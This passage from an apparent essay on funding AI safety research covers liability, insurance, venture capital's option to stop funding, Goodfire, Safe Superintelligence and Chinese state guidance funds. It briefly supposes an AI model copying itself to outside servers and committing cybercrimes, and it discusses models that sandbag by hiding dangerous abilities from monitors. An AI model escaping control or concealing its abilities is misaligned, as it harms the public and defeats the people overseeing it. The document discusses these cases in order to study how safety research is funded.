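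The firms make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. They would all be willing to pay the provider more for extra training, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. When the firms add nothing themselves, the products can be less safe if the provider underinvests.

Competition between the firms, by contrast, encourages investment in safety. A firm that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals. Tsoy's equations imply that, with five firms and products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, about 57% of what a firm gains from a small cost reduction comes out of its rivals' profits. Firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This isn't necessarily too much for society, since total profit doesn't include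 the harm that accidents do to customers.

Adding competitors can lower the overall level of safety, because each firm sells less and so has less reason to invest. In a market with many firms the effect reverses, because the provider collects a fee from every firm and may do all the safety training itself.

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for the finished products. If this is stricter than what the firms would choose themselves, they invest more, and the provider never invests less. If the minimum applies to the provider's model instead, firms do less training of their own. A modest requirement may then shift the cost to the provider without making the products safer, while a demanding one does make them safer. Either rule, if too strict, could stop firms using the model or drive the provider out of the market. Fines also increase investment but reduce profits. Subsidies increase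 both investment and profits but cost public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with only one firm buying from the provider, found that weak regulation could make safety worse.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only safety problems that more data reliably reduces. Nobody in the model tries an untested method, so there are no failures to tolerate. The results suggest that ordinary commercial pressure can drive much of this routine safety work, and that the remaining problem is how to divide the cost.

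### A simulation that includes funders

Dave and colleagues built a simulation with more of the relevant participants. It includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, 51 groups of consumers and four types of funder, and runs for 40 simulated months. In some runs, language models make decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. In others, all the participants follow fixed rules.

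The main experiment tested whether benchmark scores track users' satisfaction more closely when evaluators keep the test questions and their weighting private. In the language model runs, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One of those three was clinical reasoning. Its private version put more weight on general reasoning, where the simulated developers were strong, and less on medical knowledge, so scores rose although the models were no better for users.

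The simulated funders are not evidence about how real funders behave. The venture capitalist's instructions are to invest for returns, the government funder's are to prioritise safety, and the foundation's are to support long-term research and the public good, so a simulated foundation that backs long-term research is following its prompt. In the fixed-rule runs, the government funder and the foundation even score developers with the same formula, which multiplies recent growth in market share by a term that falls as incidents become more frequent.

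None of the four formulas includes how a funder treats people whose project has failed. In the simulation, spending on safety always produces some improvement, so no safety project fails outright. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. One hypothesis comes from a version in which the evaluator sells developers extra attempts and early access to new benchmarks. In two language model runs, scores tracked satisfaction slightly less well and developers spent about one percentage point less of their budgets on safety, but two runs are far too few to confirm either effect.

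### Harm to people who are not customers

The travel agencies pay for their chatbots' mistakes, but an AI system can also hurt people who have nothing to do with its developer. Trout gives the example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims cannot take their business elsewhere. They can sue, but the company can pay only what it has, and because of limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they invested.

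Suppose a company worth 20 can earn 1 by releasing a model, with a 1% chance of an accident that does 500 of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is 5, so the release is bad for society. But the shareholders benefit, because they expect to gain about 1 and lose only 0.2 (1% of 20). Now suppose a safety project costing 1 would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent 2.5 of damage on average but save the shareholders only 0.1, so they have no financial reason to fund it. A venture fund with stakes in many companies would lose only one of those stakes in the accident.

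Evidence from other industries supports this reasoning. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's finding that compulsory insurance helped.

How much this explains about AI companies is less certain. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover, and concludes that the largest technology companies could pay it but many start-ups might be unable to. Trout nevertheless doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is only an intuition, though a reasonable one, and it concerns a fairly small catastrophe, whereas a severe pandemic would cost far more than any company could pay.

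Trout puts more weight on competition for customers and investment. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric, a firm whose survival depends mainly on avoiding lawsuits may take even more care than is efficient, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners their future profits. A firm more worried about poor sales takes too little care. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are like the second firm, since falling behind their competitors is a more immediate threat than a rare disaster.

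### Insurance as a way to pool the benefits

Trout proposes making the leading AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally all from one specialised insurer or from a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. If premiums rise with risk, a developer has to pay now for accidents it might otherwise never pay for. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

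A shared insurer would also have a reason to fund safety research. A new safety method reduces the claims it pays, whichever developer uses the method, and the insurer has no stake in which developer gets ahead. In the earlier example, five developers would each keep 8% of a project's benefit. If those gains came as lower claims, an insurer covering all five could collect 40%, more than the 25% it needs.

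American car insurers set a precedent by jointly funding an institute that rates cars for crash safety and researches improvements such as headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers. Carmakers have less to gain from such headlights than insurers do, because the headlights protect people in other cars.

The nuclear industry is a more awkward precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators created an inspection body and a mutual insurer, which now uses the inspections to help set premiums. But they already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer at the time of the accident. Trout suggests that mutuals may be better at getting competitors to cooperate. The operators could equally have cooperated because the accident had frightened them.

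Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to hide information. Even if insurance worked well, Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. They would be more likely to fund evaluations of dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, and possibly interpretability. Most alignment theory would still need other funding.

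### The case that markets already reward safety

Some economists would find much of this too pessimistic. Polinsky and Shavell argue that when a product harms the people who buy it, market forces can partly or fully substitute for liability law, because customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous. In some of the models Trout reviews, competition between similar products even produces more safety than is efficient. Some AI companies already promise to cover the legal costs of business customers who face copyright claims, and insurers have begun to sell policies for smaller AI failures. Labs often say safety is good for business.

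Reputation matters too. Dave and colleagues cite an estimate that Volkswagen's emissions scandal damaged other German carmakers' reputations by the equivalent of losing 34.6% of a year's American sales, or 23.5% after allowing for customers who switched to them from Volkswagen. An AI company could expect a comparable disaster to be very expensive.

These arguments are convincing for failures that are frequent, easy to notice and harmful to customers. They are weaker when customers cannot judge a model's safety even after using it. The Volkswagen case also shows that a scandal may hurt innocent competitors, so the company taking the risk does not bear all of the harm. And a company can protect its reputation by hiding problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear operators pressed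 for a settlement to stop the bad publicity.

Trout also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. That share was about the same whether or not the description of safety research included biased AI, but fewer people chose "much more" when it did. Trout infers that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. The inference is rather indirect, and experts may be wrong about priorities. But there is also a theoretical reason to expect this neglect, because companies can lose sales when customers notice biased decisions, but not over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

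A method for detecting sandbagging is somewhere in between. Business customers would presumably pay something to know that a model was doing its best work, but probably not enough to fund the seven-year interpretability project, because much of the method's value lies in catching a model that hides dangerous abilities, and many of the people such a model would endanger are not customers.

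## Venture capital and the right to stop funding

Venture capitalists often invest in companies with nothing to sell yet, but they want a cheap way to find out whether a company will work and the right to stop funding it if it won't. Economists call that right an abandonment option. The funder can stop paying partway through but doesn't have to.

A funder can hold the option to stop funding and still tolerate failure. The option is a term of the deal that both sides accept at the start, whereas tolerance is how the funder treats people after an attempt has failed. A charity that pays a grant in yearly instalments also has this option, and may never use it. Tian and Wang in effect measured tolerance by how long venture firms waited before using theirs. The option protects only money that the investor hasn't spent, unlike the buyback clauses in some Chinese contracts, which aim to recover money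 already spent.

### What the option is worth

Suppose a project costs $10 million in total and has a 10% chance of paying $60 million. An investor who must fund it to the end would spend $10 million for an expected return of $6 million, and so refuses. Now suppose the investor can learn whether the project will succeed after spending $1 million. There is a 90% chance that it will fail, in which case the investor stops there, and a 10% chance that it will succeed, in which case the investor spends the other $9 million. The expected cost falls to 1 + 0.1 × 9 = $1.9 million while the expected return is still $6 million, so the investor accepts.

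If the answer comes only after the investor has spent 8, the expected cost is 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.2, and the investor refuses again. The investor has the same right to stop in both deals, but in the second, stopping saves only 2. With these numbers, the investor accepts only if the answer arrives before they have spent about 5.6.

The test result also has to be informative. Suppose a test that costs 1 never rejects a project that would have worked but passes half of those that wouldn't. The investor then pays the other 9 in 55% of cases, for an expected cost of 5.95, and barely breaks even. If the test passed 60% of the bad projects, the expected cost would be 6.76 and the investor would refuse. A sandbagging detector that has caught only models trained to sandbag has passed a weak test of this kind.

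Venture capitalists need early tests because they are poor at predicting which companies will succeed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a study, done with William Kerr, of one large and successful American venture firm. The scores that partners gave companies at the time of the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the companies eventually did.

In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's example, a startup needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so an investor who pays for everything at once loses $1 million on average. An experiment could show whether the real chance is 10% or zero. The investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9 million for that experiment alone. If it costs only $5.5 million, the investor can afford to spend up to $45 million on the second stage instead of $11 million. A modest fall in the cost of the first test can therefore make a much larger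 project worth starting.

### The price of a promise to continue

Founders have reason to dislike this arrangement. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that someone with a secure job may not leave it for $100,000 and a real chance that the investor will close the company in six months. The same person might leave for several million dollars, even if the project is no better. A safety researcher with a well-paid job at an AI company faces much the same choice.

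An investor can attract such people by promising to fund the project to completion, but will want a larger share of the company in return. In the table below, every project needs 10 in funding, and the investor learns whether it will succeed after spending 1. The last two columns show the share of the company the investor must own to break even.

| Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Share needed if the investor can stop | Share needed if the investor has promised to continue |
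|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 12 | 68% | 83% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 38% | 83% |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 16% | 83% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 32% | 167% |

The promise to continue costs the investor the remaining 9 whenever the project fails, so it costs more when failure is more likely. For the safest project, the founder has to give up an extra 15% of the company. For the project with a 10% chance of being worth 120, the founder has to give up an extra two thirds or so. The project worth 60 can't go ahead with the promise, because the investor would need 167% of the company to break even.

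The central idea of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's working paper *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* is that tolerating early failure costs investors more when a project is more experimental, so investors who tolerate it choose less radical projects. Only investors who do not tolerate early failure will fund the most radical ones. A later version, *Innovation Policies* (2017), presents this as a trade-off between encouraging people to experiment once they have funding and funding experimental projects in the first place. In both versions, investors competing for founders may all offer tolerance, which leaves no capital for the most radical work.

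Competition of this kind exists. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf quote the manifesto of Founders Fund, an early investor in Facebook, in which the firm boasts that it has never removed a founder. They also cite research by Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, which found that venture funds owned by corporations tend to be more tolerant of failure than ordinary funds, and that the companies they back innovate more. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this tolerance may explain why corporate funds earn lower returns. That fits the theory but hardly proves it, because corporations also invest for reasons other than financial return.

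The theory is consistent with Tian and Wang's finding that companies with patient investors produce more patents. Patience could make an investor's companies more inventive while making the investor less likely to fund the most unusual ones.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider an investor who promises, as a general policy, to keep every project going. Promising to support the people instead costs less. If the investor in the project worth 60 stops after bad news but gives the team another 1 to find something else to work on, the expected cost rises from 1.9 to 2.8, and the share the investor needs rises from 32% to 47%. The founders give up noticeably more, but the project can still go ahead. A funder that ends projects quickly and looks after the people who worked on them could avoid much of the trade-off, provided researchers believed it would keep its word.

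### Which safety projects give an early answer

Investors can probably find out soonest whether AI security products work. A company that sells a filter to stop people from tricking a chatbot into leaking data can hire testers to attack the filter, and will know within weeks how many attacks succeeded. Tools that monitor a model while customers use it are almost as quick to test because ordinary use produces failures every day. A company that sells evaluation tools can find out in a few months whether developers will pay for them.

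But the first evidence investors get is often about sales. A monitoring tool that catches wrong prices and invented refunds may sell well and still miss a model that is deliberately hiding something. Few customers would notice, since they have no list of such cases to check the tool against. Strong early sales would be enough for an investor to continue, but they would be little evidence that the tool can detect deliberate concealment, the rare case that matters most for safety.

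Interpretability research takes longer. A team may soon find something recognisable inside a small model, but it could take years to learn whether the method works on the largest ones. In alignment theory, other researchers may check a proof quickly, but they may not know whether its assumptions hold for very capable systems until somebody builds them. An investor in that work would get an answer only after 8 years, or after 10.

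Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf have evidence from other industries that cheap early tests attract investment. Cloud computing let software companies rent computers instead of buying them, and industry observers estimated that the cost of first testing an idea fell from $5 million to less than $50,000 in about a decade. With Michael Ewens, they found that investors then backed more young and unproven founders in the parts of the industry that benefited from cloud computing. They suggest that cheap tests also draw capital away from fields where tests are slow and expensive, such as biotechnology and clean energy, even if society needs them. Within AI safety, a boom in monitoring tools could similarly draw investors away from alignment theory, though few of them were likely to fund it anyway.

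### Fund life and the next fund

A typical fund's ten-year life limits how long it can wait. Managers usually need to show progress much sooner, because they go back to pension funds and endowments for their next fund every few years, often before they have sold many of the companies in the current one. They can point to other investors who have since paid a higher price for shares in the same companies.

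A company is most useful to its investors if it can persuade a new investor to fund it within two or three years. A seven-year interpretability project could be going exactly to plan in its third year and still have no results that would persuade a new investor. Its backers would have the right to stop funding it, but no good information for deciding whether they should.

A company that makes good progress can also run out of money because investors in general have become cautious. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk. They looked at early-stage investments made from 1984 to 2004 and found that startups funded in busy markets (the 75th percentile of activity) were 75% more likely to fail than those funded in quiet ones (the 25th percentile). But among the companies that went public, those funded in busy markets had higher valuations, more patents and more citations per patent.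 Investors seem to take on more unusual projects when they expect others to pay for the next stage.

Investors can protect a company from financing risk by giving it more money at the start, but they then give up much of their option to stop funding it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this tradeoff is most severe for the most novel companies, because that is where the option is most valuable. A safety startup with an unusual idea may therefore find it easiest to raise money during an AI boom and be among the first to lose funding when the boom ends.

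### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools, shows how far venture capital can go in funding safety research. Less than a year after it was founded, it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included the AI developer Anthropic. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the money would support research and Ember, a platform the company was developing with customers. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced less than a year later, in February 2026, that Goodfire had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led that round, and the other investors included Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

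Goodfire calls its product a "model design environment". PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* reports that customers use it with Goodfire's staff to learn what a model is doing, improve its behaviour and monitor it in use. One of the investors expects the new money to fund research, the next version of the product, and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences, according to Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*.

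This is much more than venture capitalists would have offered the seven-year project. Goodfire works in the same field, but its investors could check its progress twice within about two years, and it had customers to show them. Work-Bench also had personal reasons for confidence, because it had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company.

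The valuation gives some idea of what the investors expect in return. If they want to earn 12 to 15% a year over seven years and think Goodfire has a one-in-three chance of success, with nothing left if it fails, the company has to be worth roughly $8 billion to $10 billion when it succeeds. It would have to be worth more if later funding rounds dilute their stake. Companies that want safer models might spend the large sums needed to justify that valuation, but Goodfire has a strong reason to look for other customers as well.

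The company's plans already extend beyond safety. Interpretability may help a biologist find out what a model has learned about disease, which would be valuable but would not make AI systems safer. A customer who uses the product to design a better model may make it both safer and more capable. How much of the $200 million counts as safety research depends on how one classifies this mixed work, and a research team inside the company might not agree on the classification.

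### Safe Superintelligence

Venture capitalists have also put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that planned to sell nothing for years. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only intended product is a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. On its website, SSI promises "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and says its business model insulates its work from short-term commercial pressures.

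Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA made an investment in SSI that both companies called substantial. They did not disclose the amount, but Reuters and Bloomberg put it at about $5 billion, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026). FutureSearch found that by 25 November 2026 SSI had about 50 staff and had released no model, product or paper.

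Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, is a partial exception to the rule that venture investors need early results. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, though it had no product. An investor from the first round could show that increase to its own backers, such as pension funds, so research with no product can suit a venture firm's timetable as long as new investors keep paying more. Few research teams could count on this. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off much of the modern interest in AI, and investors were presumably paying for his record.

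SSI's investors have also kept the option to stop funding it. They paid in three stages, and before the largest one NVIDIA got what the companies' announcement calls "rare access into the company's closely guarded research" (NVIDIA, 2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said its research was now worth scaling up and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. NVIDIA seems to have had an early signal after all, from the research instead of from sales. A less famous safety team could in principle offer investors the same kind of private inspection, if it had results that an outsider could judge.

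NVIDIA differs from a typical venture investor, though, because it makes the processors that SSI will use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them. NVIDIA could then recover some of its money even if SSI never sells anything, whereas an ordinary fund would have to wait for a buyer for its shares.

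Such a buyer may exist. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and SSI refused. Gross then left for Meta's own superintelligence lab. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that venture capitalists are more willing to pay for a first experiment when large companies might later buy the startup, because a funding shortage is then less likely to destroy it. The possibility of a sale makes a long wait less worrying for SSI's investors, but it is less reassuring for safety, since a company like Meta might want SSI's staff mainly for their skill at building more capable models.

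Sutskever has become less committed to the original plan. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how SSI would make money, and he replied that "the answer to that question will reveal itself". Asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe". He liked being out of what he called the rat race, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought the work might take longer than expected, and he now saw more value in showing the public powerful AI before it becomes overwhelming. Even under the original plan, he said, SSI would release its system gradually.

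Beyond those reasons of principle and practicality, it is hard to tell whether investors have also applied pressure. Globes wrote in August 2026 that some were thought to be pushing for progress towards a product, but named no source. The same article reported a prediction by one investor, Gavin Baker, that SSI would launch its first model within days, but no launch followed. FutureSearch now estimates a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

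Sutskever also argued that having no product leaves more money for research. Other AI companies spend heavily on running their models for customers, sales staff and product features, so SSI's research budget was closer to theirs than the totals suggested. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that OpenAI had to divide its computing power among many more projects. He may be right that SSI can test a new idea on a smaller budget, but it later sought ten times as much computing power to scale that idea up.

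SSI is good evidence that venture money can support research for more than two years without a product. It is much weaker evidence that venture money supports safety research. SSI says it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but it has published nothing, so outsiders cannot tell how it divides its effort between the two. Other developers also cannot use any safety method it has found. A much smaller grant to a team that publishes its work might do more for safety at other developers.

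### Halcyon Futures and mixed funding

Some funders make both grants and investments. Halcyon Futures helps start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers, up to $3 million to new nonprofits, and venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more. It can therefore support a researcher before there is an organisation to invest in, then choose a grant or an investment depending on whether the work is likely to earn money.

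A grant can also make a slow project acceptable to ordinary investors. In the example where the answer comes after 8 has been spent, an investor expects to spend 8.2 to earn 6. If a donor pays a little over 2.2 of the early cost, the investor's expected cost drops below 6 and the project can go ahead. The donor would be subsidising a company that other people own, but this might still be worthwhile if most of the benefit goes to the public.

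Halcyon reports that it has helped to launch 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million from later funders, and has supported 200 career changes. That averages about $17 million per organisation, although a few large rounds could account for most of it. The total also doesn't show how many of them would have found money without Halcyon, or what happened to the people whose projects failed.

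A funder that makes both grants and investments may be tempted to favour grants that raise the value of its shares. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, also invests in companies, but by default it donates all its shares in those working on AI or biosecurity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. Manifund reports that, according to the foundation's website, Coefficient plans to make a total of hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027.

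### Could a market for safety outgrow grants?

Investors in safety companies can reasonably argue that sales could eventually pay for more research than donors do. Goodfire raised $150 million in a single round, more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger philanthropic funders, gave in all of 2025. A company with paying customers doesn't have to ask a donor to renew its grant, and its customers find faults that researchers would not have thought to test for. If every business came to expect safety from its AI supplier, as it expects security from its bank, the research budget would grow with the use of AI.

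Manifund expects Coefficient Giving alone to give $1 billion to reducing catastrophic risks in 2026. To match that, safety companies that spent a fifth of their revenue on safety research would need combined sales of $5 billion a year. Such sales are plausible in an industry growing this fast, but Goodfire's valuation so far reflects investors' hopes rather than its revenue.

The stronger objection is that customers will pay for a tool that stops a chatbot from embarrassing them, but will probably pay less for protection against disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Venture money would therefore probably favor the tool. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf reach a similar conclusion about innovation in general, arguing that some projects that would greatly benefit society but are too expensive for profit-seeking investors to test belong in universities or government.

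Companies in a growing market might still help such projects indirectly by training more researchers and making better tools, but they might also hire away the few people who would otherwise have worked on them. If the seven-year interpretability team became a company, it would probably sell a monitoring tool to support itself while it worked on sandbagging. By the third year, its investors would know a lot about the tool's customers and very little about whether the sandbagging research would work. If money then ran short, they would have an obvious reason to keep the tool and drop the research.

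## State guidance funds and protection from blame for losses

When a startup fails, venture capitalists lose money that everyone involved knew was at risk, but if a Chinese state fund loses its stake, auditors may ask who is to blame for the loss of public property. Since 2024, national and local governments in China have been promising not to punish fund managers for honest losses. If managers believe these promises, state funds could become more tolerant of failure than most venture capitalists. Otherwise, the funders are professing a tolerance they don't practise, a possibility that the argument's third premise has to rule out.

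### From the public budget to a company

The money comes from a government budget, funded mostly by taxes and land sales. A province, for example, sets up a fund and looks for partners, whom Chinese officials call "social capital". The term covers state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. According to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a government fund's partners are frequently these state companies and banks, and a government agency typically acts as general partner with a veto over investments.

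Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of government fund money then passed through at least one more fund before reaching companies. A province with 1 billion yuan might take a quarter of each of four 1-billion-yuan sub-funds, so that 4 billion yuan reaches companies. Each sub-fund has a manager who picks the companies and later sells the shares. The official who approved the spending can therefore be three contracts away from the company that lost the money.

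By June 2024, China had more than 2,000 government investment funds managing about 4.5 trillion yuan (roughly $620 billion), according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (Yang, 2025), an article in a Chinese securities newspaper. In the first half of that year, investors wholly or partly controlled by the state supplied over 80% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity and venture capital. Founders who want to avoid state money, even indirectly, therefore have few other sources of funding.

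### Why one loss can matter so much

"No loss of state assets" and "lifetime accountability" constrain local governments when they buy shares, according to KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* In principle, an official could have to answer for an investment long after changing jobs.

This kind of supervision is hard on managers who invest in startups. Suppose a state fund puts 10 million yuan into each of ten startups, and each has a 20% chance of returning 80 million and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is 160 million on the 100 million invested. But about eight of the ten investments will fail, so a manager who must answer for every loss separately can expect eight inquiries even if the fund makes its expected profit. If the manager instead puts 10 million into each of ten established companies, each with a 95% chance of returning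 11 million and otherwise nothing, the expected return is only about 105 million, but there is a 60% chance that no investment fails and the manager faces no inquiries.

Judging the whole fund at the end of its life would help the bolder manager, who would then be blamed only if fewer than two of the ten startups succeeded, which happens about 38% of the time. With thirty startups, the chance of an overall loss drops to about 12%. Even then, a manager might want some protection in case a well-run fund still lost money.

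Oversight also depends on where a fund's money comes from. Guo Libo, who founded a research firm that follows fund investors, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that funds paid for purely from the budget are relatively flexible, but that those involving state-owned assets face stricter oversight. Many funds combine budget money with state-owned assets, and their managers may not be sure which standard an auditor will use. KrASIA, which published the interview in English, also reports that local governments have set up too many funds for established industries and too few for venture capital, partly because they are conservative about risk.

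### Document No. 1

The General Office of the State Council (2025) addressed these problems in the first national guidelines devoted to government investment funds, which it finalised on 2 January 2025 and published on 7 January. People in the industry call the guidelines Document No. 1, after their official number.

Under Document No. 1, funds are to act as "patient capital". Governments should set each fund's lifespan to suit its purpose, use funds to keep investment going through economic downturns, and follow early investments with later ones in fields that need long-term support. For venture capital funds, governments may contribute a larger share than before, allow a longer lifespan, and wait longer before evaluating performance.

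Evaluators must tolerate normal investment risks and may not "simply use the profit or loss of a single project or year" to judge a fund. Because of the word "simply," a failed project could still count against a manager alongside other things. The liability exemption is weaker, because the State Council encourages governments to create one for people who exercised due diligence and followed the rules, but doesn't require it, and leaves the standards to be worked out later.

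Document No. 1 also directs governments to punish fund employees for negligence and favouritism, and to prosecute them if they have committed a crime. Any sensible exemption has to exclude such cases. But negligence and bad luck can look alike after a loss. An auditor who already knows that a company failed can usually find a warning that the manager should have noticed.

Some regions had exemption rules before 2025, but KrASIA reports that state-owned companies, auditors and fund managers applied them inconsistently. A finance department's promise gives a fund manager limited protection if an auditor interprets due diligence differently years later.

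### Guangdong and Shenzhen

Guangdong, the southern province that includes Guangzhou and Shenzhen, eased its evaluation of state-owned venture capital firms before Document No. 1, under rules that took effect in October 2024. Caixin's *Guangdong to Encourage Investment by State-Owned Venture Capital Firms With New Rules* (2024) noted scepticism about the rules' effect and calls for more detail on who would be accountable for losses.

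The province then drafted broader measures to carry out Document No. 1. The Guangdong Department of Finance's *广东省政府投资基金管理办法*, in the version circulated for comment, contains an exemption that is generous on paper. A loss does not lead to punishment if the people responsible followed the proper decision procedure, obeyed the law and sought no private gain, and the government writes the loss off. Evaluators ignore the profit or loss of any single project or year, a rule that appears in the draft without the qualifier "simply". In principle, they also don't examine the individual companies that a sub-fund has bought. Funds don't have to aim mainly at profit and may do without a target rate of return.

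However, the same draft makes it expensive for managers to wait for returns. They draw their fees on the state's share of a fund from gains or interest, and in principle not from capital. *China's Guangdong Ends Gravy Train for Underperforming State Fund Managers* (Chen and Song, 2025) reports that Guangdong put this rule into effect on 31 May 2025. Managers had generally drawn their fees, normally around 1% of the amount invested, from a fund's total assets even when it lost money. Hu Bo, a finance scholar at Renmin University, objected that an investor who appoints a manager should be prepared to cover legitimate operating costs.

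The fee rule looks a little like Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration, which pays nothing for early success and a lot for later success. But Manso's researcher can wait to be paid, while a fund manager has to pay salaries from the first month, and a company bought at its earliest stage may produce no profit for many years. Managers who live on their fees would do better to choose companies that will be profitable soon, even if nobody would blame them for choosing the others.

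Shenzhen's approach is more piecemeal. In its venture capital plan for 2025 and 2026, *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）* (2025), the Shenzhen Municipal Government promises to improve evaluation and exemption from blame and to treat different types of fund differently, but gives no figures for acceptable losses. The city's Nanshan district went further, setting up a direct investment fund of 500 million yuan and raising the permitted loss on a single project to 100%, from the 50 to 70% typical of similar investments, according to China Daily (2025). Huangpu district in Guangzhou had already allowed a 100% loss on direct seed and angel investments, the earliest kinds, according to Mok (2025) in *Guangzhou Development District (Huangpu District), Implementing Rules for Direct Equity Investment*.

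A startup that fails often leaves nothing to recover, so the most common kind of failure puts a manager over a 70% loss limit, and only a 100% limit covers it.

Shenzhen also issued guidelines in 2025 for recipients of government research money at universities, hospitals and companies. The guidelines cover projects that stall because of technical difficulties or remain incomplete because the researchers had to explore new methods. If there was no misconduct and the researchers took reasonable steps to correct their errors, the failure should not affect their performance evaluations or stop them from applying for government projects again, according to Zhang in *China's tech hub Shenzhen mandates leniency for innovators whose state-funded projects fail*.

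| Rule | Whom it protects | What it tolerates | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong draft measures | Officials and fund managers | Any loss after proper procedure and without private gain | Managers' fees depend on gains or interest |
| Huangpu district, Guangzhou | Those making direct seed and angel investments | Loss of the whole investment | Lasts three years from February 2025 |
| Shenzhen venture capital plan | Fund managers | No figure set | Expires at the end of 2026 |
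| Nanshan district, Shenzhen | Managers of one district fund | Loss of the whole investment | 500 million yuan in total |
| Shenzhen research guidelines | Researchers and their institutions | Failed projects without misconduct | Do not cover losses on shares |

Most of these rules protect the person who spent the money, and only the research guidelines protect the person whose project failed. The guidelines are the closest of the five to full tolerance for failure because they concern whether a researcher gets another chance.

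### The national fund

The national venture capital guidance fund, launched in December 2025, has a longer horizon than almost any private fund. It runs for 20 years, with 10 for investing and 10 for selling (Zhu, 2025, *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*). A company funded in the tenth year could therefore have another ten years to prove itself, provided the sub-fund that bought its shares was allowed to last that long.

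The fund has three tiers: a national company, three regional funds (around Beijing, Shanghai and the Hong Kong area), and sub-funds that choose companies. It began with 49 sub-funds and 27 investment projects, and officials expect more than 600 sub-funds eventually. If the fund reaches its target of 1 trillion yuan, 600 sub-funds would average about 1.7 billion yuan each. Sub-funds don't have to invest a set amount in any particular place, which frees them from the common obligation to back local companies even when there are better ones elsewhere.

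Guo Fangming, a finance ministry official, said the ministry would judge the fund on its policy results and on whether it operated properly, not on the short-term profit or loss of single projects or years. The ministry was applying the language of Document No. 1 to its own money. Xinhua reported that the planning officials who helped create the fund also intend to monitor compliance online and in person. A manager in that position might be fairly bold in choosing companies to back but still very careful to follow procedure.

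The central government's 100 billion yuan is a tenth of the intended total. The other 900 billion yuan has to come from local governments, state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors, all of whom have their own rules about losses. If a provincial investor in a sub-fund needs its money back after seven years, the sub-fund may not be able to wait longer, even if the ministry is willing to.

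### Buyback clauses

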